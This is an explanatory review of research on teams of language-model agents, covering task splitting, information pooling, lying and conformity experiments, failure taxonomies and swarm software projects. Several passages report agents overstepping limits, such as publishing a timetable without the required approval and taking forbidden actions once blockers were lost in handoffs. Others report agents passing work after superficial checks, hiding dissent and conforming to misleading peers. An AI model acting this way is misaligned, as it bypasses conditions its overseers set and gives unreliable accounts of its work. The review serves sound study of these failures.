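Records of individual runs show that the teams gained by reading sources in parallel. To assess a company, one agent can read regulatory news, another its official filings and a third the reports on its operations, and a lead agent then combines the findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and ran out of steps before it had looked at enough of them.

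To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, by contrast, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three had nothing useful to do, and their messages used up the budget. The two sets of tasks scored almost the same on the study's measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42), but they differed in whether agents could work on the parts independently.

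The paper also offers a rule of thumb, which is that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule comes from an equation that predicts performance, in which the terms that matter here are

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P)\,\log(1+n)$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $P$ is the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The bracket becomes negative once $P$ is more than $0.040/0.236 = 0.17$ standard deviations above average, and this corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The reasoning behind the rule is plausible, since a good agent leaves few failures for others to prevent while the cost of coordination stays the same.

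The exact threshold is unreliable, because the data are compatible with any value from −0.074 to 0.155 in place of 0.040, and the threshold changes greatly across that range. In the table, a team of peers improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time, while a team with a lead did much worse than a single agent that succeeded 34.4% of the time. The full equation accounts for 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, compared with 36% for a much simpler one that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. The equation was better at predicting which arrangement would do best, and was right in 87% of new cases.

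This study understates how well separate agents can do, because its final step combined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The results therefore provide little evidence about majority voting. Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead only 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate.

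The comparison was at "equal cost" only in the sense that the study matched the maximum number of steps. To reach the same performance, the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. They may still have finished sooner, which the success rates don't reflect. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Today's agents succeed more often on tasks of this length, so by the study's reasoning a team should now help less with them. A project like the Fermat proof is different, because one agent has practically no chance of finishing it within a day.

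It is harder to say how many agents a team should have. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams developed applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total consumption kept rising as the team grew. Until the team reached eight, each new agent added fewer tokens to the total than the existing agents used on average, and after that each added more. The operator of an eight-agent team therefore still pays more in total than the operator of a smaller team, and has to decide whether the result is worth the extra money.

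### The price of splitting information

Some of a team's losses come from conversation itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured them with 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can usually solve alone. They gave one agent the whole puzzle. Then they split the same puzzle between two copies of the model, so that neither half was enough to solve it, and let the copies talk for up to 50 exchanges. The tax is the difference between the average scores,

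$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}$$

where each score runs from 0 to 1 and averages 50 attempts. The single agent could also review its answer once, to make up for the second look that a partner provides.

In this comparison the pair has no information that the single agent lacks, so it can hardly do better. The weakest of the 11 models tested lost about half of their solo success when working in pairs. Stronger models lost less, but even the best lost some. Every model lost the most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a grid when each agent sees only part of it. In these puzzles the agents have to agree on where to count from and which way is up, and one misunderstood step spoils the rest of the path.

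The researchers traced the failures to four habits: agents stated facts that neither had been given, failed to ask for facts they lacked, proposed an answer before putting both halves together, and accepted a partner's answer without working it out again. Most failed conversations showed at least two of these. When the researchers added an instruction against each habit to the prompt, the pairs recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 points). The model stayed the same, so a good part of the loss must come from how agents talk rather than from what they can work out.

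Pairing a weak model with a strong one gave a score between those of two weak copies and two strong copies. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, and one of each scored 0.73. That is well above the midpoint of 0.61, so the strong agent made up for some of its partner's mistakes. But an operator who already has the strong model gains nothing by adding the weak one.

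Sun and colleagues used artificial puzzles with only two agents, and they chose how to divide the information between them. An operator who can give one agent all the information avoids the loss that comes from dividing it. That loss is unavoidable when the material is too long for one agent to read or when different owners hold different parts of it.

### What makes a job suit a team

The main advantage of a single agent is that it keeps everything it has read and done in one memory, whereas a team has to compress what it knows into messages. But a long job produces more text than a model can take in at once. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, an earlier attempt from Tsinghua University to formalise parts of the classification of finite simple groups. Its longest run lasted more than nine days, and the system had to condense its accumulated text hundreds of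 times. An agent that continues from a summary of its own work is in much the same position as another agent taking over that work, so on a job this long, using a single agent no longer avoids the need to compress information and pass it on.

Both the lone agent and the team depend on a good shared record. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens without one: "statements drift, dependencies tangle, context decays, and local repairs corrupt distant work". It uses a single Lean file as the plan, the unfinished proof and the record of progress. Four kinds of agent write, audit, fill in and repair this file. Prove2Me's graph and the second Fermat run's SQL database served the same purpose. An agent could find its next task with one short query instead of a conversation with hundreds of other agents.

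Better coordination can save a lot of money. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared an old and a new agent swarm from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Both built SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The better coordinated swarm reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor was testing its own product, but the result fits the Fermat project, which had failed with capable agents and then succeeded on a new platform.

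Good records help a team only if the work can be divided among agents. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks in parallel, avoided repeating work that several tasks needed, and made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. One of its proofs contained 30,298 statements and definitions, and the longest chain of dependencies among them had 458 links. If every item took equally long and had to wait for the items it depended on, an unlimited number of agents could finish about 66 times as fast as one, so the proof's structure allowed a much greater speed-up than 4.2 times. Some of the difference presumably arose because steps took unequal time and some changes had to be made one at a time.

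Prove2Me loosened even the kind of limit that a 458-link chain imposes, by letting agents build on statements that nobody had yet proved. This works because a Lean statement specifies exactly what an agent may assume and what someone must later prove. The Minecraft tasks have no such stable boundary between steps, because each move changes the situation for the next one.

An external checker also lets agents rely on each other's work with little effort, however large the team. Once Lean has accepted a proof, 999 other agents can use the result without rereading the proof. In the financial tasks, the lead agent had to read and judge every contribution itself, which was manageable with a handful of agents but would not be with a thousand.

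A team is worth using when the work splits into parts that agents can do separately, a checker can accept or reject each part, and agents can easily look up the state of the project. The mathematical projects met all three conditions. Financial analysis met mainly the first, but a small team still did much better than one agent. The council's bus report needs one table and one calculation, so a single agent with a short checking script would probably do it as well as any team.

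## Do agents pool what each of them knows?

A team that divides up the reading benefits only if its decision uses the facts each agent finds. Psychologists have used hidden-profile tasks to study this problem in human groups since the 1980s. Most language models do badly at these tasks in groups, even when a single agent given all the facts almost always answers correctly.

### Four agents and a bus depot

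Suppose the town council asks four agents to recommend a site for a new bus depot, either Station Road or Mill Lane. Eight equally important facts bear on the choice. Each agent has read the council's summary, which contains four of these facts, and one further document of its own.

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Station Road costs less | Station Road | all four agents |
| Station Road is closer to the town centre | Station Road | all four agents |
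| Station Road already has a workshop | Station Road | all four agents |
| Mill Lane has room for more buses | Mill Lane | all four agents |
| Mill Lane has a power supply for electric buses | Mill Lane | agent 1 |
| Mill Lane already has planning permission | Mill Lane | agent 2 |
| Mill Lane has no neighbours to disturb at night | Mill Lane | agent 3 |
| Mill Lane is safe from flooding | Mill Lane | agent 4 |

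Each of the four agents knows all three points for Station Road but only two of the five for Mill Lane, so if they voted now, all four would choose Station Road. If they pooled all eight points first, the majority would favor Mill Lane. Adding voters with the same summary wouldn't help, because their errors would be correlated.

Sharing one fact isn't enough either. If only agent 1 shares its fact, the other three see a tie at three points each, while agent 1 has learned nothing and still prefers Station Road. The agents have to share three of their four private facts before they all prefer Mill Lane. No agent has an obvious reason to share first, because each one's private fact looks like a minor point in favour of the worse site.

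### How people do

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave this kind of problem to groups of four students, who had to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the researchers split the information so that each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, 18% of 38 groups chose A. The students knew that other members might have different information.

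Discussion strengthened the initial bias. Where the split favoured candidate B, B's support rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven groups with split information chose A, but each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

Stasser and Titus attribute this to biased sampling. A group mentions only some of what its members know, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each agent in the depot example has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows. The probability that a shared fact comes up is then $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%, compared with 30% for a private one. Three or more of the private facts come up only about 8% of the time. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which here means repeating the shared facts.

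*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) reports that, across 65 studies, human groups talked far more about shared facts than private ones. They also solved hidden profiles much less often than groups with complete information solved the same problems.

### How language models do

Anthropic ran a version in which four agents discussed two options, such as two investments or two properties, and then voted. It ran 400 episodes with each model. In groups of Mythos 5, the best model in the test, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%.

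With two options, guessing would be right half the time, so most of these groups did worse than chance. This would be expected if they usually voted for the option the shared facts favoured. In this version an agent's private knowledge should be decisive, so the agent has to recognise that it matters and the others have to believe it. Anthropic compares the results with those of human groups, where people either never mention their private facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

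*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces a larger test, HiddenBench, with 65 tasks. In one of them, four agents choose among three places of refuge. They all know that a bridge leads to West City. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so an agent may not realise that its fact matters until it hears the other.

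Across 15 models from 2025, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Discussion did help, since agents were right only 8% to 22% of the time beforehand. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67%, which was much better than their members could do with only their own facts. A model's skill at solving the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well it did in a group.

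Human groups weren't much better. On three of the tasks, they chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for individuals who had all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 23.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for single agents that had all the facts.

### Do agents keep facts back, or fail to use them?

To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%, which shows that the agents could use the facts well once they had them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective, with accuracy reaching only 46.7% on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

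Putting everything into the first message works for a dozen facts but not for a thousand documents. A less demanding remedy is to fix the order of the discussion. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. The agents weigh the evidence and vote only after these rounds. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 groups reached 80% on the same 18 tasks, and groups of two Gemini models reached 73% and 74%. Something similar may help people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups with one kind of AI facilitator repeated shared facts about half as often as groups without one.

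Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven. This trend is rough because each group size had its own tasks, and groups of seven had only five.

Agents may also hide the fact that they disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each agent for its answer twice per round, once in front of the group and once privately, with a promise that nobody would see it. They also built a simple model of the discussion. An agent that disagrees with the majority around it hides this with probability $c$. If it does, its private answer also switches to the majority's with probability $a$. If it speaks openly, the visible disagreement makes agents reconsider, and $\gamma$ is the net rate at which this corrects mistakes. When nearly everyone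 is wrong, the number of agents with the right answer changes each round by the factor

$$\Lambda = 1 - c\,a + (1-c)\,\gamma$$

The right answer spreads if this factor is above 1, which happens when $c$ is below the critical value

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

For example, when $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, $c^*$ is about 0.55, so a team can recover from a wrong consensus if its members hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

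In tests with nine language models, teams gained less from discussion the further they were above their critical value. Telling the agents to answer honestly made them hide less. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained more from discussion with this reasoning switched off. With it on, they changed their private answers to match the majority's more readily. They also shared mainly the evidence for their own answer, much like the people in the biased sampling account. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence with the group.

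Hidden disagreement can't be the whole explanation, though. When agents always had to state their private answer, only GPT-4o mini gained more from discussion. The other three models in that experiment already gave the same answers in public as in private. The agents also couldn't argue freely, since each could share at most one clue per round.

In other tasks, agents share their information and still fail. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among two to 100 agents. These agents had to calculate with data that arrived in pieces, whereas HiddenBench agents had to combine about a dozen sentences. The Silo-Bench agents exchanged data actively but often couldn't combine it, so forcing them to disclose more would probably have helped little. The best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged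 a 36.9% success rate. On the hardest tasks, where any agent may need data from any other, groups of 50 or more never succeeded.

### One liar among four scouts

In all these tests the private facts are true, but Anthropic's companion experiment adds a liar. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout may be unreliable, but because the reports overlap, a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

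Anthropic compared the listener with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. If a route takes 20 minutes and two honest scouts report this, but the liar reports 50, the average is 30, so the strategy picks a 25-minute route instead. "Learn who lies" drops a scout's reports once they have contradicted those of two other scouts. With the liar's reports dropped, it estimates 20 minutes and picks the faster route.

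The listeners' accuracy fell as the scout lied more often, but how much it fell varied widely between models. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models, Anthropic's mid-range line, fell to as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the accuracy of a listener with perfect knowledge of the liar. However, a scout that lies at a fixed rate is a fairly easy opponent compared with a cleverer one, which would tell the truth for weeks and lie only about the most important decision.

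### The trust dilemma

An agent that doubts any claim made by only one other agent is less likely to be misled by the lying scout, but it will also ignore the one agent that knows about Mill Lane's planning permission. Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting solves one problem but makes the other worse.

Suppose an agent hears 100 claims that go against the consensus, and half of them are true. If it accepts 80% of them at random, it accepts 40 true claims and rejects 10 false ones, so it judges 50 correctly. If it becomes more sceptical and accepts only 20% at random, it accepts 10 true claims and rejects 40 false ones, so it still judges 50 correctly. To do better, it has to tell true claims from false ones. An agent that accepts 90% of the true claims and only 20% of the false ones judges 85 correctly.

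Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, and it could hardly have done so just by being more trusting or more suspicious than the other models. Better judgement can therefore ease the dilemma, but the results don't show what Mythos 5 based its judgement on.

Adding a sceptic to the group has mixed effects, which is consistent with the dilemma. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23.3% to 49.2% accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. The Gemini agents were already pooling their facts well on these tasks, so the dissenter probably hindered them.

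### What sways the agent that decides

In many teams, a single agent reads what the others have written and gives the final answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied what persuades such an agent. The agent read the opinions of five peers, some of whom were told to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity from a test of social bias. The text never contains the answer to these questions, so the right response is "unknown".

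| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 27.8% |

One or two misleading peers made almost no difference, but a majority did. The reasoning model o4-mini was not much more resistant than GPT-4o, and it did considerably worse with three misleading peers.

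The researchers gave no peer a title or formal rank, but they varied how capable the peers were. On difficult exam questions, the small model Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% against three misleading copies of itself and 22.6% when the three peers ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the larger model scored about ten percentage points lower on bias questions whose text contained the answer. Arguments that stressed the peer's expertise or logic also swayed the larger model on exam questions, but had little extra effect on the smaller one.

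These models are old. Their prompt also told them to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain why, so some of what looks like conformity may be obedience to the prompt. But an agent that summarises its peers will often have similar instructions, and a lying agent can easily write at length and sound like an expert.

### Trusting by source and record

Anthropic proposes making trust depend on the source and its record. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents usually meet without such a record, though reputation systems might provide one.

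Even when agents have a record of their peers' past accuracy, they may ignore it. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave small models two peers, one of which had answered all the earlier questions correctly and the other none. Then, without warning, they made the reliable peer wrong and the other right. A model that relied on the record should have followed the peer that was now wrong, but the accuracy of one Qwen model on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It was evidently judging mostly by the peers' answers and reasoning. Its accuracy still dropped to 48.7% when both peers were wrong.

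Their remedy is to separate the two judgements. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer, and then receives the new question, the peers' answers and the profile. On programming problems where peers gave answers without reasons, this raised an untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7%. The method depends on peers staying as reliable as their records suggest, so an agent that trusts the record will also accept a previously reliable peer's first mistake or lie.

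The best recent models can judge how far to rely on a partner when they are told how the partner behaves and what each action costs. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts included enough information for the researchers to calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the other models in 56.5% to 81.5%. Checking too much was a common fault. In 32 scenarios where no test was worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to run one 29 times.

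The listener in the scout experiment had no such description of its sources. Anthropic reports that all its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but tended not to act on this unless prompted. For now, the harness may have to prompt them, for example by showing each agent its peers' records before their answers.

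## Why do teams with one shared goal fail?

Agents that share a goal and have all the facts they need can still fail as a team. They redo finished work, fail to pass on instructions, or accept untested results. Researchers have read thousands of logs of failed runs to learn which faults are common, and Anthropic has tried to get a team of up to 80 agents to build one game.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

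*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known classification of failures in agent teams. It covers 1,642 traces, which are complete logs of what the agents in a team wrote and did, from seven frameworks (ready-made harnesses for agent teams), including the ChatDev pipeline. The researchers started without a fixed list of faults. They described what had gone wrong in the traces they read, then merged and redefined their descriptions until they had 14 types of failure in three groups. The table gives each group's share of all the failures recorded.

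| Group | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

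System design failures are faults in the team's setup, such as its prompts, roles and stopping rules. For example, a user asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and the team wrote a program with a fixed list of words. The team used a fixed list again even when the request explicitly ruled one out.

In an example of misalignment, a lead agent tried to log in to a phone service through another agent. The other agent knew the required format for the user name but didn't tell the lead, and the lead didn't ask, so the logins kept failing. In an example of failed verification, ChatDev's reviewing agents passed a chess program after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but the program still had bugs that appeared when it ran.

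The paper reports an agreement of 0.88 between annotators. This is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the annotators agree and $p_e$ how often they would agree by chance. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed 94% of the time. But this figure covers only three people and 15 traces. A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human annotators was lower, at 0.77. The percentages in the table are therefore mostly one model's judgement. (Those from an older version with about 200 traces, 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, still circulate, for instance in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).)

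The misalignment group also contains less misunderstanding between agents than its name suggests. Its largest type is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without a partner. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, reread traces labeled as misalignment. In 258 of the 423 traces in their main set, the "partner" was a program that only ran code. In another 242 traces from other frameworks, they found only 39 that clearly showed one agent failing to take account of what another knew or needed.

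### What newer models still get wrong

Cemri and colleagues' traces come from older models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama. Their finding that agents check work badly has held up better than their others. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to three newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and found that wrong verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other fault. A forecasting pipeline in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how this can happen. Its later agents never checked whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance before turning it into a confident probability.

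*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. These agents had different principals, so they had more reason to check each other than members of a single team do, although their interests coincided in many of the scenarios.

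The shares of other kinds of failure may have changed. Ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9% of the failures Cemri and colleagues recorded. But in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where a working agent could consult a stronger model, ignoring advice and wrong verification were the two dominant errors. The agent ignored advice much more often when repairing software than in the study's other set of tasks. None of these studies repeated the original tasks with newer models, so they can't show how far the overall shares have moved.

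### A condition lost in a handoff

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that agents often change the limits on a task when they delegate part of it, for instance by dropping a price ceiling or a required approval. This can happen without any agent making an obvious mistake, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a town council moves several bus stops and asks a team of four agents to publish the new timetable on Friday, but not before the accessibility officer has approved the moved stops. Without that approval, the old timetable stays in force.

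| Agent | Work done | Note to the next agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | plans the job | Draft the timetable for Friday. The accessibility officer must approve the moved stops before publication. |
| Drafter | writes the timetable and sends the list of stops to the officer | Timetable ready for checking. The accessibility officer is dealing with the moved stops. |
| Checker | compares every time with the route data | All times correct. Accessibility review in hand. Ready for Friday. |
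| Publisher | publishes the timetable on Friday | none |

By Friday the officer has not replied. The publisher puts the timetable online anyway, and passengers in wheelchairs turn up at a stop they can't use.

The lead's note left out the rule about keeping the old timetable, which the drafter didn't need, but included the ban on publishing early. The drafter's note was true, since the officer did have the list. The checker only had to check the times, which were right. The publisher received a correct timetable and a date, but no condition. An official who compared each agent's output with the note it had received would probably pass all four. To find the fault, the official would have to compare the publisher's action with the council's original instruction, which only the lead had seen.

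The decisive change was in the drafter's note, which turned a condition for publishing into a report on what somebody else was doing. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measured the effect of such changes. When agents directly received the state of a blocker (something that forbids the next step), every blocker stayed in force and no agent took a forbidden action. When the handoff instead left the blocker to someone else, much as the drafter's note did, 76.7% of blockers lost their force and agents took the forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. The original permissions were the same throughout. Other rewordings turned a missing authorisation into an optional check, or an expired exception into a precedent for carrying on.

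Even if each handoff is fairly safe, a long chain of them may not be. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) used Cemri and colleagues' traces to estimate how often a single handoff goes off target. The estimates run from 2.3% to 5.6%, depending on which failure types count. If handoffs fail independently at a rate $q$, the chance that at least one of $h$ handoffs fails is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^h$$

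A typical ChatDev run had about 20 handoffs, which gives a chance between 37% and 68%. The annotating model marked some kind of misalignment in 62.1% of ChatDev's traces. The estimates come from the same data, so this figure doesn't independently confirm them. Ishfaq and Melo's doubts about what the labels mean also apply to the estimates.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that keeping the raw record works better than giving agents more elaborate instructions for writing notes, because a writer leaves out whatever it does not yet know to be important. The paper recommends storing the full record outside the agents' working text and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. If that is impossible, the next best choice is a longer summary. In the timetable case, the publisher would have needed the council's original three sentences. A harness that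 blocked publication until the approval was on file would be safer still, because it wouldn't depend on how any agent interpreted a note.

### Agreeing too soon

Pipelines can lose an instruction between agents, but in a debate every agent can usually see the question. To study how debates fail, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of mostly three to seven agents answer questions about subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, usually over five rounds or fewer. All the agents ran on freely available models, some of them very small. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers built their taxonomy of failures from the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

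A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed debate on a card and tagged its faults, with evidence for each. The model sorted the tags into six broad categories that the researchers had set in advance, such as reasoning, consensus and recovery. Software grouped the tags that fitted none of these so that new types could emerge. As a check, three people each described what had gone wrong in 200 of the debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they named matched one of its detailed types.

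Failures of recovery appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, but a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But the agents agreed prematurely in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents had first seen each other's answers.

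Hindsight may explain part of this difference. The model that labelled the failed debates knew they had failed, whereas a model that didn't know the outcome labelled the successful ones. In a later test, the researchers had 304 debates labelled without revealing the outcome. The debates were paired by question, with one in each pair ending in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. Premature consensus was about equally common in both groups.

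The later test measured how early a program could detect a failure. After each round, the program predicted whether a particular fault would begin in the next one, based on how the answers were split, which agents had changed theirs and how confident they claimed to be. It did not read the messages.

| Fault | Warnings that were right | Faults caught in advance | Debates classified correctly | The same if the program never warned |
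|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing prematurely | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Never resolving a disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Not recovering after an agent answers "unknown" | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

A simple rule that warns whenever the agents disagree caught 97% of premature agreements, but only because it warned in almost every debate. The third fault is easy to predict because an agent has already said that it doesn't know. A rule that warns after any such answer caught 92% of these cases, and 74% of its warnings were right.

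Some faults can therefore be predicted one round ahead, though only the last fairly reliably. A warning doesn't mean the final answer will be wrong, since all three faults were about as common in debates that ended well. Pitre and colleagues suggest matching the response to the fault, for example by checking the evidence before a premature consensus forms, but they didn't test whether this improves the answers.

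### Eighty agents and one game

A software team has to produce many parts that work together, unlike a debate, which has to produce one answer. To test agents that depend on each other more than its bug hunters did, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based, open-world fantasy browser game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository, and each agent had its own virtual machine. The experiment covered five Claude models.

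An agent in such a project submits each change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the main version. Anthropic tracked what share of these requests the swarm merged. It also measured how much agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share $w_f$ of each file $f$, its code-sharing score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_f w_f\,(1-w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}$$

An agent that wrote all of its own files and edited no others scores 0. One that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5, and one that wrote a tenth of each of ten files scores 0.9. Anthropic used the median agent's score for each swarm.

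Agents running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In swarms of 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged very few. The share they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but only because their agents hardly worked together. The median agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 had a relatively high code-sharing score and also merged a large share of its changes. Mythos Preview is more capable than Sonnet 5 in most respects, so general ability doesn't seem to explain the difference.

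Keeping to one's own files can be reasonable. Human programmers also divide a project into modules so that they don't get in each other's way. Anthropic points out that agents have an extra reason, because passing on context takes them about as much work as acting on it. Writing a function itself may be less work for an agent than explaining to another agent what it needs. But the parts of a game have to fit together eventually, and an agent that knows only its own files can't judge whether they do.

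Neither measure covers the quality of the games, and none of them were good. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste, which better merging wouldn't fix. *CooperBench* (2026) uses a stricter measure. Two agents each add a feature to the same software, with features chosen so that careless changes will clash. The agents succeed only if their changes merge and the combined code passes the tests for both features.

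### Do roles and a chief agent help?

Anthropic gave its game-building swarms three different prompts, but the choice of prompt made little difference. One simply told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified which types of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

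Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, seems to contradict this, reporting that self-organising agents outperform designed structures. The experiment mainly compared four ways of coordinating, across about 25,000 runs and eight models. A judge model rated the team's answer from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | How agents got their roles | Score, first test (8 agents) | Score, later test (16 agents) |
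|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | each read all the finished contributions, then chose a role or sat out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | one agent assigned the roles and the others worked in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Announced intentions | all announced a role, then all made a final choice | 0.510 | not reported |
| Full autonomy | all chose at once, seeing only the roles from past tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

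The paper's title overstates its results. The winning arrangement was 14% better than a coordinator in the later test and 44% better than full autonomy in the first, but it was only partly self-organised, because the experimenter fixed the order in which agents took turns. The agents with the most freedom did worst, partly because several picked the same role, and a coordinator beat them by 27%.

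The comparison with the coordinator also mixes two differences. Agents in the fixed order chose their own roles and could read everything their predecessors had finished. The coordinator's agents worked at the same time, so they could not read each other's finished work. Dochkina separately compared free and assigned roles with eight agents, and the effects were small and went in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with assigned ones, while the weaker GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with assigned ones. Letting agents read finished work may explain more of the 14% than letting them choose their roles.

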